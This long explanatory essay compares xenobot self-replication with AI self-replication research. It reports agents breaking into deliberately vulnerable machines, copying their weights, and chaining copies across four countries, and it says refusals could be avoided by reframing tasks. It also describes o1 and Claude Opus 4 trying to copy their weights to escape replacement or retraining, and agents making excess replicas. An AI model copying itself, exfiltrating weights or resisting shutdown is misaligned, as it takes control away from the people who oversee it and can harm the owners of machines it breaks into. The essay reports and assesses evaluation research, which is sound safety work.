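Few random shapes produced any offspring, so the fraction gives them partial credit, as in Lohn and Reggia's search. In one run, the most successful lineage began with a rounded shape whose largest pile reached 74% of the threshold, for a score of 0.74. A ring-shaped descendant produced one offspring, which built a pile that reached 51% of the threshold, for a score of 1.51. A later C-shaped descendant produced two full generations.

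After scoring the 16 shapes, the algorithm made an altered copy of each and added one new random shape. It compared the resulting 33 in pairs, deleting a shape if the other scored higher and was evolutionarily younger, until 16 remained. The preference for younger shapes kept early successes from crowding out other shapes. The team carried out 49 runs, each taking 48 hours on eight graphics processors. The winning shapes were diverse, but many were lopsided Cs with one narrow opening. A C was the best design that the team could also make from living tissue.

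The cluster carries loose cells along in the mouth of the C while more collect, forming one large pile. A sphere has no pocket, so cells can presumably slip away around its sides. Brown (2021), in *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, quotes Kriegman as wondering why the design has one tiny mouth instead of five. The threshold suggests an answer, because 150 voxels gathered in one mouth make a pile large enough to become an offspring, whereas the simulator would delete five separate piles of 30.

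In the simulator, a pile had to be two-thirds the size of a simulated sphere, whereas a real pile needs only a sixtieth of a parent's cells. Kriegman and colleagues chose this cautious threshold to compensate for inaccuracies elsewhere in the simulator. As a result, a rounded shape could fail completely in the simulator even though real spheres produced at least one generation.

The team also tried evolving the dish instead of the parents. The algorithm found arrangements of walls that guided simulated spheres along more predictable paths, and the spheres produced more generations than on a flat floor.

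### The C-shape in a real dish

Frog tissue naturally forms a ball, so Blackiston had to sculpt the C-shapes by hand. He flattened young balls under a weight for three hours, let them develop for another day, and cut them to shape with a fine hot wire and sharpened forceps. After an hour of healing, the clusters kept their shape for the rest of their lives.

The team ran three trials with C-shaped parents, again using 12 parents in each.

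| First parents | Loose cells per square millimetre | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres, four trials | 25 or more, but under 150 | 1 in each |
| Spheres | 150 | 2 |
| C-shapes | 61 | 2, then stopped because of a fungal infection |
| C-shapes | 61 | 3 |
| C-shapes | 91 | 4 |

The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3. Some press accounts give higher counts. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, for example, gives three generations for spheres and five for C-shapes, probably because it includes the original parents.

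With only eight trials, the 2.5-fold difference is a rough estimate, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If the parents' shape made no difference, any three of the eight results would be equally likely to have come from the C-shapes. Two of the 56 possible sets of three favour the C-shapes as strongly as the real outcome, a probability of 3.6%. Kriegman and colleagues' own test gives 1.9%. The infection may have made the 2.5-fold figure too low, because the infected trial might otherwise have continued.

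The C-shapes outlasted the spheres despite having fewer loose cells per square millimetre than the spheres had in their best trial, so a greater supply of cells doesn't explain the difference. Kriegman and colleagues report that the C-shapes also produced larger offspring, after dividing each diameter by the density of loose cells. This correction is questionable, since they also found that tripling the density hardly changed the size of the spheres' offspring. But across all eight trials, lines whose first offspring were larger generally lasted longer.

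That relationship probably explains how the C-shape helped. Its offspring were all spheres, so the C-shape could gather cells only in the first dish. Larger first offspring would allow the clusters to shrink over more generations before they became too small to swim.

Kriegman and colleagues also simulated what clusters might do if they kept multiplying. They surrounded C-shaped clusters with loose wires, batteries and lights, and counted how many lights came on when the clusters happened to push the parts together. After each round, the simulator divided any offspring between two new dishes. The number of lit lights grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds, reaching 5,024 after 50. The number of dishes would have doubled each round if every dish had led to two more, so the slower growth means that many lines must have died out or failed to split. Even this growth required an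 ever larger supply of loose cells, which the simulator replenished every 3.5 seconds.

### Copying came before the search

The spheres had already made copies before the team looked for a better shape. No algorithm designed them, since an animal cap becomes a ball when someone removes it and leaves it alone. Nobody had bred frogs to gather loose cells either, and Kriegman and colleagues know of no plant or animal that replicates this way. The copying therefore emerged spontaneously. The team then targeted copying directly by scoring shapes on it, but in the laboratory this search only made the copying last longer.

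Natural selection had still supplied the feedstock, living cells that can already attach to one another and grow cilia. In his own reply to critics in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), Levin points out that evolution never selected for a working xenobot. He adds that familiar features such as cilia and sticky surface proteins can explain the behaviour once someone has observed it. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* likewise treats the copying as something that an unaltered frog genome can support when skin cells develop in a different setting.

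The spheres that first copied themselves had no blueprint, but press accounts often attributed the copying to the computer. Brown's press release describes the clusters that gather cells as "computer-designed", although it also quotes Kriegman explaining that ordinary spheres can have offspring before the line dies out. Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) credits the team with designing xenobots that copy themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Unveiled the World's First Living Robots Last Year* begins its explanation with a supercomputer's blueprint. The headline of Dezeen's *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough* suggests that the clusters evolved the ability.

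In his part of *Biological Robots*, Blackiston writes that some publications wrongly reported that the cells spontaneously generate new functions without an investigator designing them. He calls the replication "a fragile process" that depends on the investigator carefully adjusting several conditions. Levin, however, had told Grow by Ginkgo that the team spent little time optimising the conditions. Either way, people arranged the dish, the cell density and the timing, so the copying was spontaneous only in that nothing had rewarded it.

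Kriegman and colleagues filled a simulated dish with clutter, which kept the spheres from moving enough to replicate. The algorithm then searched for shapes that could replicate there and found some whose undersides raised them above the clutter and whose fronts could still push cells into piles. In this simulation, the search made replication possible in an environment where spheres could not replicate, rather than only prolonging it.

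### Whether the clusters replicate

In four of the five sphere trials, the parents made swimmers but those swimmers made no more, so these trials fell short of self-replication. In the fifth, the swimmers made more, but only once. The C-shape trials are better evidence that spheres can copy spheres, because all the parents after the first dish were spheres, and they produced one, two or three further generations depending on the trial.

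C-shaped parents do not pass on the shape that the algorithm selected. Dezeen reports that parents of any shape have spherical offspring, because unmodified frog cells naturally form spheres. Researchers therefore have to sculpt every C-shaped parent.

Offspring also receive no cells from their parents, and so no DNA. Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021) notes that reproducing organisms usually contribute some material of their own. A mutation that made one parent swim faster would not pass to its offspring, because they are made of cells from other embryos. The Conversation's *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* concludes that xenobots replicate but do not reproduce in the biological sense. An advantage in size may carry over for a few generations, but it fades. The line dwindled even though the researchers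 chose the 12 largest offspring in every round.

It is also unclear how much the parents contribute. They bring the cells together, but the cells then develop without their help. Separated cap cells form a ciliated ball once they are back in contact, even with no parent present. An undisturbed cap also forms one, so the 30 embryos used to stock one dish could have provided 30 full-sized swimmers directly, whereas 60,000 loose cells are enough for only 20 clusters of 3,000.

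The control without parents shows that something has to move the cells, but not that it must be a cluster of frog cells. A bead dragged around the dish by a magnet might also leave piles that grow into swimmers, but the bead would not have copied itself, because the swimmers would not resemble it. Similarly, a C-shaped cluster makes spheres, although these can gather cells as it does. Only the spheres produce offspring of their own kind, and they would probably do so whatever shape had started the line.

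Pioneer Works reports a related criticism from John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica. He argued that xenobots don't make true copies and that the team had merely found a better way for moving clusters to organise other cells into smaller clusters. His description of the experiment is fair. Young animals are also smaller than their parents, so size alone doesn't rule out replication. But young animals grow, whereas these clusters take in no food and have to work at their original size.

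People also supply the loose cells, change the water, add an antibiotic, separate the generations and move the offspring to new dishes. Some outside help doesn't rule out replication, since the RNA enzymes E and E′ also need a supply of prepared pieces. But with that supply the enzymes can keep replicating indefinitely, while the frog clusters decline even with fresh cells in every round.

### How the researchers answer their critics

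Levin conceded to Grow by Ginkgo that xenobots are not a biological lineage because they lack "strong heredity", but he insisted that they do make copies and that "replication" is the right word. Bongard said the paper avoided "reproduction" because "replication" was less controversial. He argued that the word fits for a roboticist, since von Neumann expected machines to copy themselves in this way.

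Kriegman and colleagues found no distinct parts in the clusters that correspond to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description. Bongard sees this as a reason to drop the distinction between a machine and the tape that describes it. A cluster's shape determines how it moves and whether it helps to build offspring, so in his words "the shape is the tape". But von Neumann's machine also copies its tape, and a C-shaped cluster doesn't copy its shape. Bongard's idea therefore explains what a parent does but not what its offspring inherit.

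In *Biological Robots*, Levin emphasises that engineers made the first generation by bringing cells together and relying on them to form something that moves. The clusters make the next generation in the same way. He calls this process guided self-assembly. The term describes the mechanism well and supports the critics' view that the cells do most of the assembly.

The most common complaint on social media, according to Pioneer Works, was that xenobots are nothing new. Developmental biologists have studied animal caps for decades, and some of them regard "xenobot" as a new name for an old preparation. Blackiston agrees that the simplest designs are spherical animal caps, that biologists already knew such tissue could swim, and that an unmodified cap should be called a cap. He says the innovation is using the tissue as a building material, with designed shapes and placements. The complaint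 concerns the novelty of the spheres and does not affect the comparison between dishes with and without parents.

The team also disagrees about whether the cells show intelligence. Speaking to Grow by Ginkgo, Levin described the copying as a problem that the cells solved within 48 hours, and *Wetware network-based AI* lists agency and goal-orientation among xenobots' capacities. Kriegman writes that xenobots have no known mechanism connecting what they sense to how they move, and Blackiston compares their cilia and muscles to windup toys. The earlier bead experiments favour this simpler account. Clusters heaped up beads as a side effect of moving, and the same movement would heap up loose cells even if the clusters had no aim of making offspring.

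### Swimming clusters of human cells

Frog embryos are unusually adaptable, so it was unclear whether cells from an adult mammal could form swimming clusters. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes such clusters, made from adult human airway cells and named Anthrobots. Single cells multiply inside a gel for two weeks, forming balls with cilia on the inside. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the balls to a liquid, where the cilia end up facing outwards within about a week. About half of the 2,281 balls they examined moved. Anthrobots are up to half a millimetre wide and live for 45 to 60 days.

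Anthrobots grow from cells that people put in the gel, and a laboratory has to add more cells to make more Anthrobots. Silver writes in *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells* that Anthrobots "do not reproduce". He says this while explaining why they are safe, and cites no experiment in which they had loose cells to gather.

Human cells may nevertheless be able to do each part of the process separately. Gumuskaya and colleagues describe methods from two other laboratories in which researchers collect single airway cells into clumps, which develop into balls with cilia on the outside. Gathered human cells can therefore mature into something like an Anthrobot, and Anthrobots can move. For kinematic replication, moving Anthrobots would also have to gather loose cells into piles, and the piles would have to mature in the same dish. When Gumuskaya's team confined several Anthrobots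 in a small dish, they fused into larger "superbots", leaving fewer clusters than before.

Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, followed Anthrobots from growth to decay. Of 28 tracked in the gel, 16 never grew beyond the initial cell, nine formed through mergers and three grew from a single cell without merging. One older cluster collected a stray filament and enclosed it while turning inside out, but a filament cannot develop into another Anthrobot. Researchers have also continued to assemble cilia-driven clusters themselves. *AggreBots* describes joining pieces of tissue in chosen arrangements to control how such clusters move.

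## What copying an AI model needs, compared with frog-cell clusters

A trained AI model is a set of files that any computer can copy exactly, so it is much easier to duplicate than a cluster of frog cells. But the copy does nothing until it runs on a suitable machine, whereas a new pile of frog cells needs only water and a few days to start swimming.

The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model acts on a computer through a harness, a program that passes it instructions, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Engineers call a model with its harness an agent. An agent that copies itself must supply the copy with the weights, a machine with enough memory, permission or some other way to use that machine, software to run the model, and power.

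### Weights and memory

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 GB, or 432 billion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second transfers it in about seven minutes.

An agent can copy only the weights it can read. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who runs one of these open-weight models has the files on their own machine. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on company servers, and customers' programs exchange text with the models over the internet. An agent based on such a model can work on a customer's computer without its weights being stored there.

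*Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some agents could multiply without copying any weights. Agents like those built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, get their particular character from a few text files, so a copy needs only those files and access to a language model hosted elsewhere. That model is part of the copy's substrate and does nearly all of its computation. Such copies spread easily but stop working if the model becomes unavailable.

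The nearest equivalent to a weights file in a frog-cell cluster is the genome. Every loose cell already contains it when it enters the dish, so the cluster doesn't have to pass it on. An AI agent would be in the same position if every machine it reached already held its weights.

The weights also have to fit in the memory of the chip that runs the model, usually a graphics processor (GPU). In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with 122 billion weights took up about 119 GB and needed two 80 GB GPUs. Rounding each weight to fewer bits saves memory but usually makes the model perform somewhat worse. At half a byte per weight, the smaller model would take up 13.5 GB and fit on a good gaming card. The rounded copy would no longer be exact, and its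 own copies would inherit the rounding.

Frog-cell clusters need a minimum number of loose cells to copy themselves, just as an AI model needs a machine with enough free memory. The clusters shrink from one generation to the next, but a model's copies stay the same size unless someone rounds the weights.

### Access, software and power

An agent may have the owner's permission to use a machine, or it may rent one if it has money and an account. Otherwise it has to break in. The frog clusters faced no such obstacle, because the researchers had already separated the cells. A swimming cluster presumably could not have taken an intact embryo apart.

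The new machine then needs an inference server, a program that loads the weights and generates tokens. The server may not start if it is incompatible with the machine's processor or operating system. The agent also has to install the harness and the prompt, which contains the copy's instructions. Loose frog cells already contain the equivalent machinery.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting one A100 costs $1–2 an hour, and renting two H100s, a newer processor, costs $5–8. Running the smaller model on one A100 for a week would therefore cost about $170–340. If the model runs on a machine that has been broken into, the machine's owner pays instead, at least until they notice. Frog-cell clusters live on their own yolk until it runs out. A model has no fixed lifespan, but it stops running as soon as its machine loses power.

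### Tests that left out the break-in

Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can copy itself when told to. The UK government's AI Security Institute published a set of such tests, called RepliBench, in 2025. Its four areas are obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing the model on new hardware, and keeping it there. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families.

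That score is generous, because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a better than even chance of passing. RepliBench also scores each task separately, whereas a model copying itself has to complete them all in sequence. A model with an even chance of completing each of four stages would finish all four only 6% of the time. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that success on its measure of self-replication ability had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

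Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves on computers they could already use. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they used two open-weight models: the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They gave the models a harness with tools for operating a computer. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, over ten trials, the Llama model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of cases and the Qwen model in 90%. With so few trials, the difference may be due to chance.

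A typical agent first explored its machine to find out how it was running, then made a plan and dealt with problems as they arose. Some agents stopped conflicting programs or restarted the system. In one scenario, the researchers had the agent copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies.

The group then tested more systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of 32 could copy themselves. One was Qwen2.5-32B, which is less than half the size of the earlier models and succeeded 70% of the time, according to Air and colleagues.

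The 2024 paper warns that such models could form an uncontrolled population and take over more computers. The tests provide little support for this, because the researchers supplied the access and the hardware. But the tests do show that, given both, even fairly small models could find their own files, copy them and start the copy.

### A chain of copies across four countries

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, combined the break-in and the copying in a single task. In most runs, two software containers on a GPU server acted as separate machines. An agent ran in one, and the other ran a web application with a common type of security weakness, included deliberately. The researchers prompted the agent to gain control of the second machine and install a working copy of the model and harness there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

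The open-weight models copied their own weights. They split the work between two sessions, one for the break-in and one for the copying, because a single session would have exceeded the context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The Claude and GPT models ran on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install the 122-billion-weight Qwen model instead.

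The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Gained control of the target | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | the 122B Qwen model's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
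| Claude Opus 4.5 | the 122B Qwen model's | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the 122B Qwen model's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 installed another company's model in 81% of its runs, the highest rate in the study. This is evidence of skill at the task, not of Opus 4.6 copying itself. The same applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which installed the Qwen model in 33% of its runs. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, never succeeded.

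The Claude models had less trouble breaking into the target than copying themselves to it. Opus 4 gained control of the target in every run but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights, but most of its copies never answered a request. Most of the improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which came out nine months apart, was therefore in moving and installing a large model. Air and colleagues attribute most late-stage failures to a full context window or a transfer that timed out "rather than capability limits". That distinction is slight, since any agent that copies itself has to cope with slow transfers.

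Runs with the Qwen models failed at different stages. With the 122-billion-weight model, half the agents that gained control never started the second session. With Qwen3.6-27B, nearly all started it and transferred the weights, but 11 of 27 failed to get the inference server running.

Refusals also lower the success rate. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it made a working copy in only 7% of all its attempts. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and that they could often avoid them by presenting the task as a competition or a safety test. Someone who wanted to spread an open-weight model could also retrain it to stop refusing.

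To test whether a copy could make further copies, the team saved the state of a machine after a successful run and started the next run from there, against a different target. The largest Qwen model made a working copy in 19% of runs in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The frog clusters also declined, but the cause here must be different, because the weights were the same in every generation. The copies broke in more often than the original, in 94% and 96% of runs compared with 64%. The decline came from later failures, during transfer and installation. Some of these failures may have been due to differences in how each agent had set up its copy, and some to the change of target.

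In another experiment, Air and colleagues used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, transferred its weights and harness, started the copy and gave it the same prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, an average of 54 minutes per copy. At one gigabit per second, transferring the weights would take only about seven of those minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

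The chain shows that copying can continue for several generations, but gives little idea of how often it would. This model had a 33% success rate in the main tests, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The agents also never had to search for a machine, because the researchers had arranged for each one to find the next target under the same name.

As with copiers in a soup, a population of agents grows only if each makes more than one working copy, on average, before it stops running. An agent that succeeds on a third of its attempts needs three attempts per copy, and one that succeeds on 6% needs about 17. An agent can repeat failed attempts, so a low success rate would not prevent growth if vulnerable machines were plentiful. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet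 have suitable GPUs, and an agent would also have to reach one and break in.

### Small models on household devices

A model that could run on ordinary household devices would have many more potential hosts. Anthropic examined this possibility in a report of 12 October 2026. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the report's five steps for self-replication: find a device, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the weights and supporting software, start the model, and repeat from there. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes tests of several steps, but no test showed a small model completing the whole cycle on real devices.

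In the first, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, had to set up an inference server on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight, including a small Nvidia board, Apple computers and a Google data-centre chip.

The second test used off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each and had 1 to 4 GB of memory. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion weights, which would take 13 GB even at half a byte each. Anthropic therefore split one copy across 15 boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph takes five to six minutes.

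Anthropic estimated that setting up inference on a new device would take Gemma 71–150 hours on these boxes and the smaller Qwen model 28–51 hours. Gemma's upper estimate, just over six days, is close to the week that a generation of frog-cell clusters takes.

The third test came closest to a full cycle. Anthropic connected eight Android devices emulated on cloud servers and left a way into each one open. An agent running on GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model Anthropic tested could do this without help from GLM-5.2, although The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that stronger models than GLM-5.2 also succeeded.

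GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. Tom's Hardware concludes that the models able to carry out the sequence are too large for cheap devices, and the models small enough to fit cannot complete it. Turning off GLM-5.2's server would also have stopped the spread, whereas the danger Anthropic describes depends on having no central point to turn off.

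Anthropic expects this gap to close soon. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability, to project that a model with about 30 billion weights could be capable enough by the end of 2026. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Both dates concern only the model's ability. A more capable model might need fewer tokens for the set-up, but the boxes would still produce each token slowly.

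Anthropic also estimated the computing power of a large population of such copies. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, that many could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together, the copies would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors, which would cost $100–160 an hour to rent at the prices Air and colleagues give.

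Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each, but a growing number of copies would share that work. If every copy always made another in 28 hours, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real copies would fail often and owners would take back some devices, so growth would be slower. The small amount of computing power the infected devices would provide is a stronger reason for doubt than the agent-years, although a botnet can do damage without much computing power. In 2016, the Mirai botnet, made up of cameras, routers and similar devices, cut many users off from Amazon, PayPal and other sites.

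### Weak targets and visible traffic

Critics of both sets of tests say the targets were too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them tools and directed them to systems with known weaknesses.

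Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each target had a single weakness and no defensive layers, and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. They reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in, and that AI models are getting better at break-ins anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the copying results, but the overall success rates are still not reliable estimates for real networks, because every working copy in the table depended on an easy break-in.

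O'Reilly also objects that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about household devices, which would each have to receive several gigabytes and exchange data constantly if they shared one model.

Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect large transfers, busy processors and new inference servers, but they argue that detection might still fail. The agents used several transfer methods and configured each copy differently. Organisations that work with AI also routinely move large models and run inference servers. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

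The third reason is the most persuasive, because organisations with suitable GPUs are also likely to move models around. The fourth is weaker because the ten-day figure is for intrusions in general, many of which involve much less traffic than a 100 GB transfer. Hourly doubling also could not continue for ten days, because 30 doublings would produce a billion copies and suitable machines would run out first.

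Anthropic's tests attracted similar complaints. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the network was emulated and the break-in was trivial. He also calls "self-replicating" something of a misnomer, partly because Anthropic split models across devices. In Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees signs of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver is more worried. He thinks that if a program could improvise its way into new devices without depending on a central service, there might be no single place to shut it down.

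Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but doubts they will do anything new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, though people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. A model could take over that work, which would make botnets easier to build. Copying weights to every device is an inefficient way to do this, since a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model helps only when something unexpected happens, so most of what spread would be ordinary malware.

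### The two kinds of copying side by side

The table compares the frog clusters with the open-weight agents in Palisade's tests.

| | Frog-cell clusters | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What is copied | a ball that can swim and gather cells, but not the parent's particular shape | weights, harness and prompt |
| What does the copying | the parents' swimming, then the loose cells' own development | the agent's commands, which the operating system and network carry out |
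| Feedstock | loose embryonic cells | memory and storage on another machine |
| Time per generation | about a week | under an hour |
| Fidelity | offspring are usually smaller than their parents | weights are identical, but the set-up around them varies |
| Heredity | almost none; an advantage in size fades within a few generations | changes to the weights, prompt or notes can pass on |
| What halts it | offspring too small to swim, infection, or a lack of loose cells | refusals, failed transfers or installations, a lack of suitable machines, or defenders |

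Von Neumann's machine copies its instruction tape without interpreting it, and builds a new machine to hold the copy. An AI agent can likewise copy its weights file exactly without knowing what the weights mean, but it cannot build a processor, so it has to find one that people have already made. Frog-cell clusters assemble new bodies from loose cells. They pass on no description of their shape, and rely on the genome already in those cells.

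AI agents and frog-cell clusters both rely on their substrate for much of the copying. A frog cluster contributes by pushing cells together. In the AI case, an operating system will copy any file, so moving the bytes is as trivial as the copying in the modulo-two grid, but the agent must decide which files to move, where to put them and how to start the copy. This contribution is substantial, since most attempts failed at one of these stages or during the break-in.

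An agent doesn't always supply the weights itself. In a minority of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this. If an open-weight model copied itself this way, the copy would match its parent but contain no data the parent had sent. The offspring of frog-cell clusters likewise consist entirely of material from outside the parent.

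When Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, it resembled a C-shaped cluster, which starts a line of descendants more effectively than a sphere does but produces only spheres. The Qwen model can copy itself, though less reliably than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, which could not have continued the process alone, so GLM-5.2 was more like a bead dragged through the dish by a magnet.

AI models and frog-cell clusters differ more in heredity than in speed. If someone retrains an open-weight model, every later copy of it has the changed weights, whereas a frog-cell cluster doesn't pass a mutation on to the clusters it makes. Because copying is exact, weights also rarely change by accident, so a population of copied models would have little variation for natural selection to act on.

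Agents can pass on other things, such as notes. Anthropic had instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about setting up inference. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, while Centrum.cz gives the later rate as 61–84%. Digital Trends compares passing on notes to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Only one step of the copying improved, but this required no change to the weights. Frog clusters have no comparable way to help their offspring gather cells.

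## Whether AI systems come to copy themselves without being told to

An agent that leaves notes for its successors still relies on someone to start those successors. In most of the copying tests described so far, researchers also told the model to copy itself. Those tests measure whether a model can copy itself, but they provide little evidence of whether it would do so when given a different task.

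Uninstructed copying could arise in three ways. A model might copy itself because a copy helps with some other task. Versions of a model that people copy more often might become more common, whatever their developers trained them to do. Or a piece of text might spread because users or other models pass it on, without the model's weights being copied.

### Copying as a means to another goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that very different goals would give a capable AI system the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Applied to copying, the argument runs as follows:

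1. The system has a goal that takes time to achieve.
2. It will probably fail if someone shuts it down or changes its goal first.
3. A copy with the same goal could carry on if the original stopped, and two copies can do more work than one.
4. The system can work this out, has the means to make a copy, and takes whatever action best serves its goal.

The system will therefore copy itself unless the drawbacks are too great or its goal rules out copying. This argument doesn't depend on the system fearing death. Bostrom noted that software able to duplicate itself has little reason to protect any particular instance, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

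One objection is that copying can easily do a system more harm than good. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if left undisturbed. A copy would raise that to 99% if the two fail independently. But if the attempt to copy has a 20% chance of being noticed, and being noticed leads to shutdown, the overall chance falls to about 79%. A secret copy also adds little when the developer already runs thousands of instances of the same model.

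The first and fourth premises are open to doubt too. Many tasks end within minutes, and a model trained to predict text and complete tasks may not pursue any goal beyond that. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". Developers can also train models to treat unauthorised copying as forbidden. None of this refutes the argument as applied to a system that plans far ahead and ignores such limits, so the dispute is largely about whether trained models behave that way.

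### Tests that did not ask for a copy

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Its researchers told a model to pursue a goal above everything else. The model then came across a memo saying that its developers would replace it with a model that had a different aim, and found that it could access files labelled as its own weights. In the system card, a report published with o1, OpenAI said that o1 tried to copy these files, which were fake, over the new model in 2% of cases.

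Nobody told o1 to copy anything, but the researchers gave it an overriding goal, introduced a threat to that goal and provided an easy way to avoid the threat. Futurism appears to describe the same test when it reports that an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself after being told it would be shut down, but it leaves out the instruction about the goal. The 2% figure therefore shows that a model can resort to copying in pursuit of a goal, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

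Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a few cases in which the model tried to copy its own weights in invented scenarios. This generally happened when the model was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes and could send its weights to an outside group equipped to handle them safely. Opus 4 was much more likely to continue a copying attempt that the scenario presented as already under way than to start one.

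In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory put agents in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. Each agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Its instructions did not mention replication, but it had a standard command for starting more instances, called replicas, of its own service. Each model had ten trials.

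| Model | Trials with a new replica | Replicas made in ten trials | Trials with more than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 20 | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 32 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 38 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 100% | 38 | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 100% | 44 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 66 | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task in every trial, making two new replicas each time. GPT-4o made 38 replicas in total but exceeded the required number in only one trial, so that trial probably produced about 20 of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the 21 models they tested have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

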